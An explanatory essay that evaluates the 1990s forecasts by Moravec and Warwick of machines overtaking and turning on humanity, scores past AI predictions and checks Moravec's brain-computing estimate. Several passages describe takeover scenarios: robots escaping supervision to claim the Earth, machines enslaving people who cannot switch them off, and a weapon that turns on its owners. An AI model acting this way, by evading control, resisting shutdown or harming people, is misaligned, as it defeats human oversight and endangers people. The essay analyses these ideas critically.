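# Would robots more intelligent than people turn on us within fifty years? How to judge the forecast

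## The forecast and the four claims it contains

In the 1990s a few robotics researchers forecast that machines would overtake human intelligence by about the middle of the twenty-first century. Two who drew wide attention were Hans Moravec, who built mobile robots at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics (the study of communication and control in people and machines) at the University of Reading in England. Both expected these machines to push humanity out of its leading position. Warwick's publisher compared the result with *The Terminator*, the 1984 film about a military computer network that tries to exterminate humanity. Statements like these led to the popular forecast that robots more intelligent than people will turn on us within fifty years.

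That version runs several statements together. Moravec and Warwick gave different dates for different events, and they disagreed about how the story ends.

### What they forecast, and for when

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated the computing power of the human brain, extended the growth curve of computers and concluded that computers would match it in about forty years, or near 2028, according to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese report on a new interview with him. By the mid-1990s he was naming a later year. Platt's *Superhumanism*, an interview in *Wired* in October 1995, reported Moravec's belief that robots as smart as people were possible by 2040. Moravec also gave Platt a stricter forecast, that by around 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots. Two years later he told NOVA that machines better than human beings were 40 or 50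 years off, as quoted in Afflictor's *There Will Come A Time When Robots Will Understand Us Better*.

In *Rise of the Robots*, a December 1999 article for *Scientific American*, Moravec kept 2040 as the year for "a freely moving machine with the intellectual capabilities of a human being". He added that robot intelligence would surpass human intelligence well before 2050. The line under the article's title is a more cautious forecast, that robot brains "will start rivaling" human intelligence by 2050.

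Warwick's dates varied more. In September 1995 he told a meeting of the British Association that a computer able to match some human thinking abilities would exist within fifty years, and that machines that out-think people could begin to take over the planet by the end of the twenty-first century (Connor, 1995, *Machines 'could take over planet'*, *The Independent*). The publisher of his *March of the Machines* (1997) advertised that robots as intelligent as humans were possible within ten years, and the blurb gave ten to fifty years for robots more intelligent than humans. Salon's *Professor cyborg* (1999) reported that in October 1999 Warwick was predicting computer brains at least as powerful as human ones in 20 to 30 years.

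| Statement | Event | Forecast date | Fifty years after the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1995 (Platt) | Robots as smart as people; no job that people do better | 2040 | 2045 |
| Warwick, 1995 (Connor) | A computer matches some human thinking abilities | By 2045 | 2045 |
| Warwick, 1995 (Connor) | Machines begin to take over | By about 2100 | 2045 |
| Warwick, 1997 (*March of the Machines*) | Robots more intelligent than people | 2007 to 2047 | 2047 |
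| Moravec, 1999 (*Rise of the Robots*) | A mobile robot with human intellect; then robots surpass people | 2040; well before 2050 | 2049 |
| Warwick, 1999 (Salon) | Computer brains at least equal human ones | 2019 to 2029 | 2049 |

The fifty-year periods end between 2045 and 2049, so each has about two decades left at the end of 2026. The same forecast made today would run until 2076, and the extra three decades or so would make it easier to fulfil.

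The table also shows that the fifty-year date applies to the machines' intelligence. In 1995 Warwick allowed roughly another half century between a computer that matches some human thinking and the start of a takeover, and Moravec put no date on the end of humanity. The closest thing to a dated forecast of killing is the chapter "In the Year 2050" in the revised edition of Warwick's book. Fehlinger's (1999) mailing-list post, *Re: MEDIA: Professor cyborg*, quotes passages in which machines keep castrated human labourers in camps, incinerate the worn-out ones before they are much past thirty, and gas the few wild humans who survive underground. Andrew's (1999) review for the journal *Kybernetes*, *In the Mind of the Machine*, described the chapter as a picture of the worst case, so it should not count as Warwick's estimate of what 2050 will be like.

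### Two different endings

Moravec welcomed the machines. In *Rise of the Robots* he expected people to stop working and live like comfortable retirees while companies with no human employees did all the work. He told Platt that a tax on those companies would support everyone from birth. The trouble would start when robot-run companies moved operations into space to save costs. A parent company would go bankrupt, and its abandoned research division would keep evolving unsupervised until its descendants wanted the Earth for their own purposes. Moravec did not think humanity would last long after that. He expected the takeover to be "swift and painless", and he rejected the word "demise" because he regarded the robots as humanity's children and thought they might recreate their ancestors in simulation. He considered this whole projection at least 50 percent probable.

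Moravec, now 77, has not changed his mind about the outcome. In the July 2026 interview that Huxiu describes, he holds that people will have to make way for AI, and he sees nothing evil in that. He concedes that the succession could end in a conflict like that of Oedipus, who killed his father. He also admits one large misjudgement. He had expected engineers to write advanced AI as a set of purpose-built programs, but today's neural networks learn their abilities from data, which leaves people with less control over them than he had supposed.

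Warwick expected intelligent machines to defeat people. In *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997), published the day after his book, he told readers to be ready for "a life of slavery", with human farms and perhaps human pets. He thought people might be unable to stop this because they would depend on the machines too heavily to switch them off, and he gave the Internet as an example of a system already too big to shut down. He expected the machines to treat people harshly because of how people treat less intelligent animals. His preferred remedy was to join the machines through brain implants, and he still recommended it in about 2019. He told BBVA OpenMind then, in *In the future we will link our brains with artificial intelligence systems*, that a world with machines more intelligent than humans was very dangerous and that people "may not even be around" as a result.

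On a plain reading, both men forecast the end of human dominance, and Moravec's version may well include human extinction. They differ on whether the machines would intend any harm and whether the loss would matter. It would be equally mistaken to cite Moravec as support for a forecast of robot war or as reassurance.

### Four claims in one sentence

The popular forecast holds only if all of the following are true.

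1. Machines reach human level by the stated date. *Human-level AI* is AI that can do nearly every intellectual task about as well as a skilled person.
2. They go far beyond it. *Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly all intellectual tasks.
3. They act against people.
4. They have the physical means to kill on a large scale.

Together these make up the *killer-robot scenario*, in which machines more intelligent than people attack or kill them, without human orders, on a scale that threatens humanity.

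People often treat evidence for one of these claims as if it supported the others. The move from human level to superintelligence is an example. Moravec's curve kept rising past human level, and he argued that a machine with human abilities could do what human engineers do and design better machines. Warwick likewise expected AI to "shoot ahead" within a few years of drawing level. They may both be right, but when an AI system equals a skilled person on a test, the result is evidence only of its current ability. How fast it improves afterwards depends on other facts, such as how much research work AI can take over and how much slow experiments or scarce computers delay that work.

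The gap between ability and hostility is wider. A measure of what a system can do doesn't show what aims it will pursue. Chess computers could already beat some of the best players when Warwick spoke in 1995, but their results gave no indication of how a machine would treat the people it beat. Moravec and Warwick agreed almost entirely about how intelligent the machines would become, yet Moravec expected devoted servants, at least at first, and Warwick expected slave masters.

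A hostile machine would also need the means to carry out its aim. Warwick argued in his 1997 article that intelligent networks with no way of physically affecting the outside world could take over banking, the stock exchange and trade, but no more. His scenario turned deadly only when people gave such networks missiles and pilotless aircraft. In *Kevin Warwick*, the writer Roy Christopher records an interview in which Warwick traced human dominance to intelligence "coupled with the power to do something about it". Andrew's review adds a complication that Warwick did not address. A machine more intelligent than any one person would still face people working together with the machines that remained on their side, and Andrew thought this made a takeover rather less likely.

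The inference fails in the other direction too. In an interview with Archives of IT (2019), an oral-history project, Warwick described a fighting machine that learns for itself who its friends and enemies are, and might classify its owners as enemies. He said a fairly simple machine could do this, without superintelligence. An accident of that kind would be a reason to worry about the weapon, but not evidence about whether human-level AI will exist by 2040.

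So the whole forecast can be no more probable than the least probable of its four claims, and even a large advance in AI may not make that claim any more probable. A missed date would not rule out the danger either. If human-level AI came only in 2060, the forecasts of the 1990s would have failed, but the claims about superintelligence, hostility and weapons would still be undecided.

### Weapons, bodies and software

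An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. It doesn't need to be very intelligent, and a person has decided to deploy it. When it kills, that is therefore a human act of war or a crime, and falls outside the killer-robot scenario however many people die. The malfunctioning machine that Warwick described in 2019 is an intermediate case. No human ordered it to fire on its own side, but it is less intelligent than the soldiers around it and does not threaten humanity.

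Warwick moved between these cases without much warning. One of his examples in 1997 was a defence system that automatically answers an attack with missiles or unmanned fighters, and that might "decide to fire before the enemy" if its designers made it intelligent. This system would start as an autonomous weapon under national command. It would be a killer robot in the full sense only if it became more intelligent than people and started choosing its enemies for its own reasons, and each of those steps needs separate evidence.

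The word "robot" causes similar confusion. Moravec generally meant a machine with a body that moves. His path to human intelligence ran through machines that vacuum floors, deliver parcels and repair cars, since he held that perception and movement make up most of what a brain does. Andrew noted that Warwick used "robot" and "machine" interchangeably and included computer networks that deal on the stock market. Whether some of the forecasts come true depends on which meaning is used. Suppose that in 2040 a program with no body can do the intellectual work of any lawyer, engineer or mathematician, but no robot can be trusted to clean an unfamiliar bathroom. Human-level AI would exist, since its definition covers only intellectual tasks, but Moravec's forecast that robots would do every job as well as people would be false. Moravec now says he did not expect neural networks to manage human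 conversation as soon as they did, so software has already departed once from the sequence he predicted.

### What would count as surpassing people

A forecast is useful only if someone can later check whether it came true, and nobody can check "more intelligent than humans" unless the forecaster says how to measure intelligence. Two people who had bet on Warwick's blurb could meet in 2047, agree on every fact about the machines, and still be unable to settle the bet. One could say the forecast was correct because machines are better at arithmetic, as they were long before the book came out. The other could use the meaning that Andrew found in most of the book, where intelligence is the power to dominate, and say the forecast was wrong because people still run the world. This second meaning also makes the warning circular, since machines more intelligent than people would be able to dominate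 them by definition.

Moravec's sentence about jobs is much easier to test, because one job that people clearly do better than robots in the early 2040s would refute it.

The checks follow the order of the claims, starting with the record of earlier predictions, which indicates how far to trust a date from people in this field. The next sections cover Moravec's comparison between computers and the brain, the source of his own date, and measurements of what AI can do at present. Later sections cover the step from human level to superintelligence, the reasons for expecting hostility, the means that hostile machines would have, and the armed robots that armies already use. The probability of the forecast as a whole comes last because it depends on all of these checks.

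## Scoring earlier predictions of machine intelligence

Researchers have been predicting dates for machine intelligence since 1950, and many of those dates have passed. Moravec and Warwick made similar predictions, so the earlier record gives some idea of how much to trust a date such as 2040. Most of the early dates were wrong, but judging how wrong requires checking what each forecaster said, because popular accounts often misreport it.

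### How to score an old forecast

Scoring a forecast starts with checking its exact wording. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, and the quotation became one of the best-known examples of early hype. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original sources and found that Minsky had denied the quotation when he saw it in print. The *Life* article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". It would be unfair to count this forecast against Minsky.

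The next step is to work out the forecast's deadline. "Within twenty years" counts from the day the forecaster made the statement, not from the year of a later reprint. The score should also account for any range, probability or condition the forecaster gave.

The next step is to decide what observation would show whether the prediction was right. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, recommend that the scorer restate each prediction as something observable, without making it weaker or stronger than its author meant. Some predictions are already in this form. The paper's example is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's statement that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029.

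The last step is to compare the forecast with what happened, grading intellectual and physical abilities separately. A forecast about "any work" covers both, but a robot's clumsiness is irrelevant to a forecast about typed conversation, which covers only intellectual abilities.

### Turing, Simon and Good

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950), a British mathematician who helped found computer science, proposed an *imitation game*, now called the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. This forecast is easier to score than most in the field because it has a date, a threshold and a time limit.

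No machine met the threshold by 2000. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* reported in 2025 that two models had clearly met it. Interrogators held five-minute conversations with a person and a machine at the same time, then judged which was the human. They were right 27 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 44 percent against Meta's Llama 3.1 when the models had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona. They were right 77 percent of the time against ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and 79 percent against GPT-4o, so carelessness alone does not explain the lower scores.

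Turing was therefore right about the achievement, but about 25 years too early. His estimate of the equipment was much further off. He expected a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits, or 125 megabytes. The version of Llama in the experiment has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which take up roughly 6,500 times as much space at 16 binary digits each. The forecast should be scored on the conditions Turing specified, which were five minutes of questioning and an average interrogator. Some people want harder conditions before they will say that AI has passed the test, and that may be fair if the test is meant to measure intelligence. Turing also predicted that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He named no way to measure this, and in 2000 philosophers were still disputing the claim that machines think.

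Herbert Simon, another founder of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually cite this from a 1965 book, which puts the deadline at 1985, but Muehlhauser dates the sentence to 1960, which moves the deadline to 1980. He also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to write that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, solving some unusual problems and serving customers face to face.

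Simon's caveat allows for people to go on working, but he still claimed that machines would be technically able to do everything. In economics, people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, as long as the machines' lead is even larger in other jobs.

Simon's forecast was wrong about both mental and physical work, and more so about physical work. Six years after the later deadline, Moravec (1991) wrote in *The Universal Robot* that AI programs had no common sense, and that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. Two computers at Carnegie Mellon played chess at grandmaster level, but roboticists could offer only a complicated and unreliable machine for finding and moving the pieces.

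I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing during the Second World War, gave several dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or about 1972 to 1989. He named 1978 in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would exist within the twentieth century. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, so he was forecasting superintelligence. By 1970, according to Muehlhauser, he had settled on 1994, give or take ten years.

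All of those dates passed without such a machine. But "more probable than not" is a weaker claim than Simon's. Someone who gives an event a 55 percent chance expects it not to happen 45 times in a hundred, so a single failure counts against the forecaster but doesn't refute the claim. Good also wrote that if he was wrong, people might have to be content with machines that retrieve information, translate languages, and write music and poetry, most of it uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. This fairly describes the chatbots of about 2023, which came 45 years after the date he had in mind.

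### Vinge, Kurzweil and Moravec's robots

The forecasts of the 1990s are harder to grade because several have not yet reached their deadlines. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge opened by predicting that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, which put the deadline in March 2023. Many readers know only that sentence, but he was more careful later in the paper. Because the journalist Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, Vinge gave a window, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. His thirty-year prediction was too early, but the window has four years left. His forecast also covers more than machines, because he would have accepted biologically improved people, or people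 closely joined to computers, as superhuman intelligence.

Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 can be read in two ways. If it means Turing's five-minute game, it came true about four years early. People also cite it as a forecast of human-level AI, and that version remains open until the end of 2029. A grader who reports only one of these results can mislead readers about how the forecast has done.

Moravec gave the most detailed of the six forecasts, and nearly all of it concerned physical work. In 1991 he predicted four generations of general-purpose robots, one per decade. From 2000 to 2010, reptile-like machines would follow fixed programs. From 2010 to 2020, robots would learn from reward and punishment, as small mammals do. From 2020 to 2030, they would rehearse tasks in an internal simulation and might be as smart as monkeys. Robots that reason like people would arrive between 2030 and 2040.

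Moravec predicted that some first-generation robots would clean bathrooms, cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients and tune up cars. In his 1999 article he still expected people-sized robots with lizard-like minds, able to do almost any simple chore, by 2010. Two stepping stones he had forecast did appear. A small vacuum cleaner that fits under furniture and returns to a dock to recharge was on sale well before 2010. The other was a factory vehicle that finds its own way, and Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, reported that Seegrid, a company he had co-founded, was already building such vehicles. But no robot on sale in 2010 could do the vacuuming, the dusting and the rubbish, and none on sale in 2020 could learn new housework through praise and blame.

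Machines learned by the date Moravec predicted, but as software rather than robots. By 2016 programs had used reward signals to learn video games and the board game Go, much as his second generation of robots was supposed to learn cooking. He also expected reasoning programs to be "quite superhuman" in about forty years, or near 2031, and that date looks much more likely to hold than his dates for robots. In his 1999 article, he wrote that he would be proved wrong if robots still lacked some human or animal skill once their computers matched the whole brain. Whether they match it yet depends on his estimate of the brain's computing power.

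| Forecast | Deadline | What had to happen | Intellectual grade | Physical grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | About 2000 | Interrogators right at most 70% of the time after five minutes | Met in 2025, about 25 years late | No forecast |
| Simon, 1960 or 1965 | 1980 or 1985 | Machines able to do any human work | Missed | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | End of 2000 | A machine far beyond any human intellect (more probable than not) | Missed | No forecast |
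| Vinge, 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Open | No forecast |
| Kurzweil | 2029 | A computer passes the Turing test | Met in 2025 on Turing's terms; open as human-level AI | No forecast |
| Moravec, lizard stage | 2010 | Robots for almost any simple chore | Not the point of this stage | Missed, apart from single-purpose machines |
| Moravec, mouse stage | 2020 | Robots that learn on the job | Met in software | Missed |
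| Moravec, monkey stage | 2030 | Robots that rehearse in simulation | Open | Open |
| Moravec, human stage | 2040 | Robots with human intellect and skill | Open | Open |

Moravec's 2004 account also shows how his expectations changed. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could assemble enough computing power for human-level intelligence in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he thought it would take twenty years, with the kind of effort that went into weapons laboratories. In the mid-1980s he moved the date to 2020 or 2030, this time for a computer that cost $10,000. The first two forecasts depended on money that never came, so they did not strictly fail, but anyone who heard only "ten years" in 1974 would have been badly misled.

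### Ninety-five dated predictions

Six famous forecasters are a small sample, and they are famous partly because they were bold. To look for a wider pattern, Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered these from the literature for the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of AI and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Armstrong could get a date for human-level AI from 95 of the predictions. He reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the year they gave a 50 percent chance if there was one. If a forecast was about superintelligence or something slightly below human level, he used its date unchanged.

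The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between forecasts were common. Even so, 34 of the 95 predictions, or 36 percent, placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the time of writing. These included 21 of the 62 predictions that the paper attributed to experts and 13 of the other 33. This supports a mild version of the old joke that AI is always twenty years away, although nearly two thirds of the predictions fell outside that range. The popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death found little support, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

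Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect poor results before counting any predictions. People become good judges when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. No one who forecasts the first human-level AI gets such practice. They also criticised arguments that AI will arrive once computers reach some measure of the brain's power. These arguments work only if the remaining work requires steady labour and no new insight, which forecasters often fail to show.

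Their best-known result rests on a mistake. They reported that experts did no better than amateurs, in the sense that the two groups' dates looked the same. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the public data contain no column separating experts from other people. The column used for the comparison apparently recorded how a forecaster had reached the date, and one of its labels, given to 62 predictions, was "expert authority". Good, Kurzweil and Moravec each appear in both groups, and even Warwick appears among the non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

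Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation. Researchers who work specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) put its arrival 10 to 25 years ahead in 54 percent of cases. The figure was 47 percent for futurists, 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for everyone else. Though the samples are small, they suggest that the cluster is real but strongest among people who are committed to the subject or work on it professionally.

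Armstrong and Sotala found 15 failed forecasts, whose dates had already passed, and noted that those dates had been set about as far ahead as the dates in the other forecasts. This similarity is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a list of failures contains only forecasts with early dates. A forecast made in 1970 for the year 2050, for example, could not have failed by 2012.

A larger problem is whose forecasts such a collection includes. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the individual forecasts in a later version came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists in the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* adds that people who make public statements name earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. The oldest survey supports this. In 1972, more than sixty British and American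 computer scientists said when they expected computers with adult human intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that 27 percent expected them within twenty years, 32 percent in twenty to fifty years, and 42 percent in more than fifty. The last group was the largest, and it was right to expect no such computers before 2022. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that these researchers were more pessimistic than the people who made the six early statements in the database.

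Some of the field's most quotable members promised thinking machines by 1980, but the field as a whole did not. This matters for judging Moravec and Warwick, who became known for similar public statements. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* estimates that selection of this sort makes experts' dates too early by decades, though no one can confirm the figure until human-level AI exists.

### Forecasters who expected too little

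Predictions that prove too conservative get less attention, perhaps because they disappoint fewer people. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that prophecies about technology are usually far too conservative, because people extend a straight line while science tends to grow exponentially. This was surprising coming from him, because two years earlier he had stressed how poorly computers handled pattern recognition and judgment, and had suggested that such tasks might need a different type of machine, in which no single component has a simple function of its own.

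Today's neural networks work much like that, and Moravec underrated them. In 1991 he listed neural nets among the well-publicised fads of the 1980s, which produced simple demonstrations and then failed to progress on real problems. He was right about the networks of that decade. With far more data and computing power, the same general method later produced the conversational ability he now admits he did not expect so soon.

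Recent forecasts have been too low on some measures and too high on others, sometimes within one survey. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that respondents to the AI 2025 survey underestimated the combined revenue of the companies trying to build AGI by a factor of about two. The same respondents expected a score of 88 percent by the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, but the best model reached 81 percent.

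Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo mainly graded their own forecast. In April 2025 they and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. They filled it with numerical predictions so that they could grade it later. For each quantity, they calculated the pace of actual progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65 percent, and in July, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75 percent.

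Results for individual predictions varied widely around the average. In the scenario, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue reached a yearly rate of about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete ran at 104 percent of the pace in a central run of their model, but at only 66 percent of the pace in the curve they had originally published, which contained an error. When they averaged over individual predictions instead of categories, the February figure was already 75 percent, though they considered this the worse indicator.

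At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the step from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. At 75 percent, it would run from roughly August 2027 to December 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved their range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expect growth in computing power and staff to slow down.

They graded themselves, which calls for some caution, but they published the predictions in advance and the results in a spreadsheet that anyone can check. This is close to what Armstrong and Sotala had asked forecasters to do, which was to break the problem into parts and test themselves on interim results. An error of a quarter to a third in the pace is small compared with Simon's, but it covers less than a year and concerns quantities that were already growing. Revenue and test scores from 2025 cannot confirm the scenario's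 later chapters, in which AI improves itself to superintelligence.

### What a poor record justifies

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the uncertainty around any date for human-level AI should be much larger than forecasters usually admit. For Moravec's date of 2040, this means a range of decades. Turing's forecast took 75 years to come true instead of fifty. If Moravec's 1999 forecast slips by the same proportion, his human-level robots will arrive around 2060. That would be more than fifty years after the 1990s, but well within fifty years of today. However, one case is not enough to establish a correction factor, and the range must also include dates before 2040, especially for abilities that need no body.

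A missed deadline is some evidence that human-level AI will never come, but the record does not justify that conclusion. Suppose that someone in 1965 gave human-level AI a 40 percent chance of arriving within fifty years, a 40 percent chance of arriving later and a 20 percent chance of never arriving. When 2015 passes without it, only the last two possibilities remain, and their probabilities scale up to total 100 percent. "Never" rises from 20 to 33 percent and "later" from 40 to 67 percent, so the forecaster should mostly expect a delay.

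Even good criticism of a forecast may apply only to the methods in use when it was written. In a 1965 report, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI research of the time. Muehlhauser expected to find the report weak, but judged it largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus sometimes wrote that a task was impossible for a digital computer, but he made clear elsewhere in the report that he meant a computer programmed with the techniques then in use. Engineers later changed the techniques, and digital computers can now do several things that the programs he examined could not.

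## Checking the comparison between computers and the brain

Moravec got his dates by estimating how much computing the human brain does and then working out when a cheap computer could do as much. He published his figures, so anyone can check each step.

### From the retina to the whole brain

The calculation starts with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it better than most of the nervous system, and engineers had written robot vision programs that do similar work. Moravec (1998) compared the retina with these programs in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* About a million nerve fibres leave the human retina, and each signals an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image. The retina does this about ten times a second, or ten million detections a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each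 detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

Moravec estimated that the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the whole brain computes as densely as the retina, a computer would need 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second, to match it. The factor of 100,000 is rough. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, so its volume could be up to 0.05 cubic centimetres and the ratio as low as 30,000. But at the pace of improvement he expected, a threefold error moves his forecast date by less than two years.

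Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to a 3-million-MIPS machine, with one thirtieth of the estimated power of the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply one thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, and he took the close match as support for the estimate. The support is weak because nobody had measured that fraction. One tenth or one hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the match was consistent with a wide range of estimates.

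He also estimated the brain's memory. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for each MIPS. Computers had had roughly the same ratio throughout their history.

Moravec's last step was to estimate when 100 million MIPS would cost about $1,000. The largest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he thought nobody would use one to imitate a single person. The computing power that a given sum buys had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every year in the late 1990s. According to Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998), a personal computer of 1997 did a little over 100 MIPS. Reaching 100 million would take about a millionfold improvement, or twenty doublings. A $1,000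 computer would get there in 2017 with one doubling a year, in 2027 with one every 18 months, and in 2037 with one every two years; Moravec forecast the 2020s.

### How the estimate grew while the date stayed put

Moravec had been making this comparison since the 1970s, and in that time his figure for the brain rose a hundredfold.

| Estimate | Method | Operations per second | Computer he expected to match the brain |
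|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Count the brain's switching operations | 1 trillion (10¹²) | A million linked chips, in about ten years, for a few billion dollars |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | Scale up from the retina by number of neurons | 10 trillion (10¹³) | A $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 paper | Scale up from the retina by volume | 100 trillion (10¹⁴) | A $1,000 computer in the 2020s |

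In his 2004 account of these changes, Moravec explained that he gave up counting neurons because those in the brain are usually much larger than those in the retina. The switch made the target ten times higher, and he also wanted the computer to cost a tenth as much. Together these changes should have delayed the date by several years, but new data from the 1990s offset them by showing that computing costs were falling faster than he had assumed.

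The table shows that when computers improve exponentially, even a large mistake about the brain changes the forecast date by only a few years. This is a strength of the method, but it also means that the date depends mostly on the price curve, which has to continue for decades.

### Whether the retina can stand for the brain

Moravec knew that the step from retina to brain was the weak point. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he called it "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

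The retina does more than Moravec counted. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) reports that the retina also anticipates motion, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adapts to changes in light and suppresses vision while the eye jumps from one point to another. Some recent neural-network models of the retina need far more computing power than Moravec allowed, though Carlsmith, a philosopher who was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, gives them little weight.

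It is also unclear how typical the retina is. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019), Meister, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, said the retina wasn't particularly simple compared with other neural circuits. It probably has a hundred types of cell and uses almost every chemical messenger known in the brain. He was sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to get an upper limit on the computing power human-level AI would need. He expected the actual amount to be lower, because the brain uses many noisy neurons to represent one quantity and silicon chips don't have to. But researchers have looked for sophisticated learning in the retina, such as storing images, and haven't found any, so an estimate based on it may leave out much of the work the brain does when it learns.

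Using volume as the measure is harder to defend. Anders Sandberg, who answered Moravec in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), pointed out that the retina is a flat, highly regular structure, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He preferred to compare the number of neurons. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, a ratio at least ten times smaller than Moravec's. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's figure for the brain was too low, but a smaller ratio would make it too high. His separate estimate, based on the signals that pass between groups of neurons in the cortex, was higher, at 10¹⁶ instructions a second. Moravec replied that evolution can build two small neurons or one twice as large with the same material and energy, so he expected evolution to maximize computing per unit of volume rather than per neuron.

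The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, gives some reason to side with him. Carlsmith notes that it contains about 80 percent of the brain's neurons but only about 10 percent of its volume. If neurons were the right measure, it would do most of the brain's computing. Yet a few people without a cerebellum reportedly have nearly normal intelligence, though other researchers dispute this. Volume may therefore be the better of two crude measures, but that doesn't show that cortex does as much computing as the same volume of retina.

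Carlsmith avoided the problem by starting from the brain's own signals. He measured computing in floating point operations per second (FLOP/s), arithmetic steps roughly comparable to Moravec's instructions. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives a signal between once a second and once every ten seconds, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 operations per signal, which gave a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and saw less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed.

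Moravec's 10¹⁴ falls within this range, towards the lower end. The agreement is encouraging because the methods differ, but Carlsmith stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. He also shows how misleading it can be to count the parts of a machine one doesn't understand. Counting one operation per transistor per clock tick would give 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second for Nvidia's V100, a chip for AI work that actually does about 10¹⁴.

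### Cheap computing arrived roughly on time

Moravec's price forecast has held up well. Grace (2015) compared his graph with actual prices for AI Impacts. Extended to 2015, the graph implied that hardware capable of a billion operations a second would cost $1, while AI Impacts estimated that it cost $3. At 2015 prices, enough computing to match Moravec's figure for the brain cost about $3 an hour.

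The V100 did 10¹⁴ operations a second and cost about $10,000 in 2020, ten times Moravec's target price. In January 2025 Nvidia launched the RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, with about the same speed and a list price of $1,999, which is close to $1,000 in 1998 dollars. The processing power therefore reached home computers in the mid-2020s, as Moravec had predicted. But Grace reports that in 2009 he thought price cuts had slowed since 1990 and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years.

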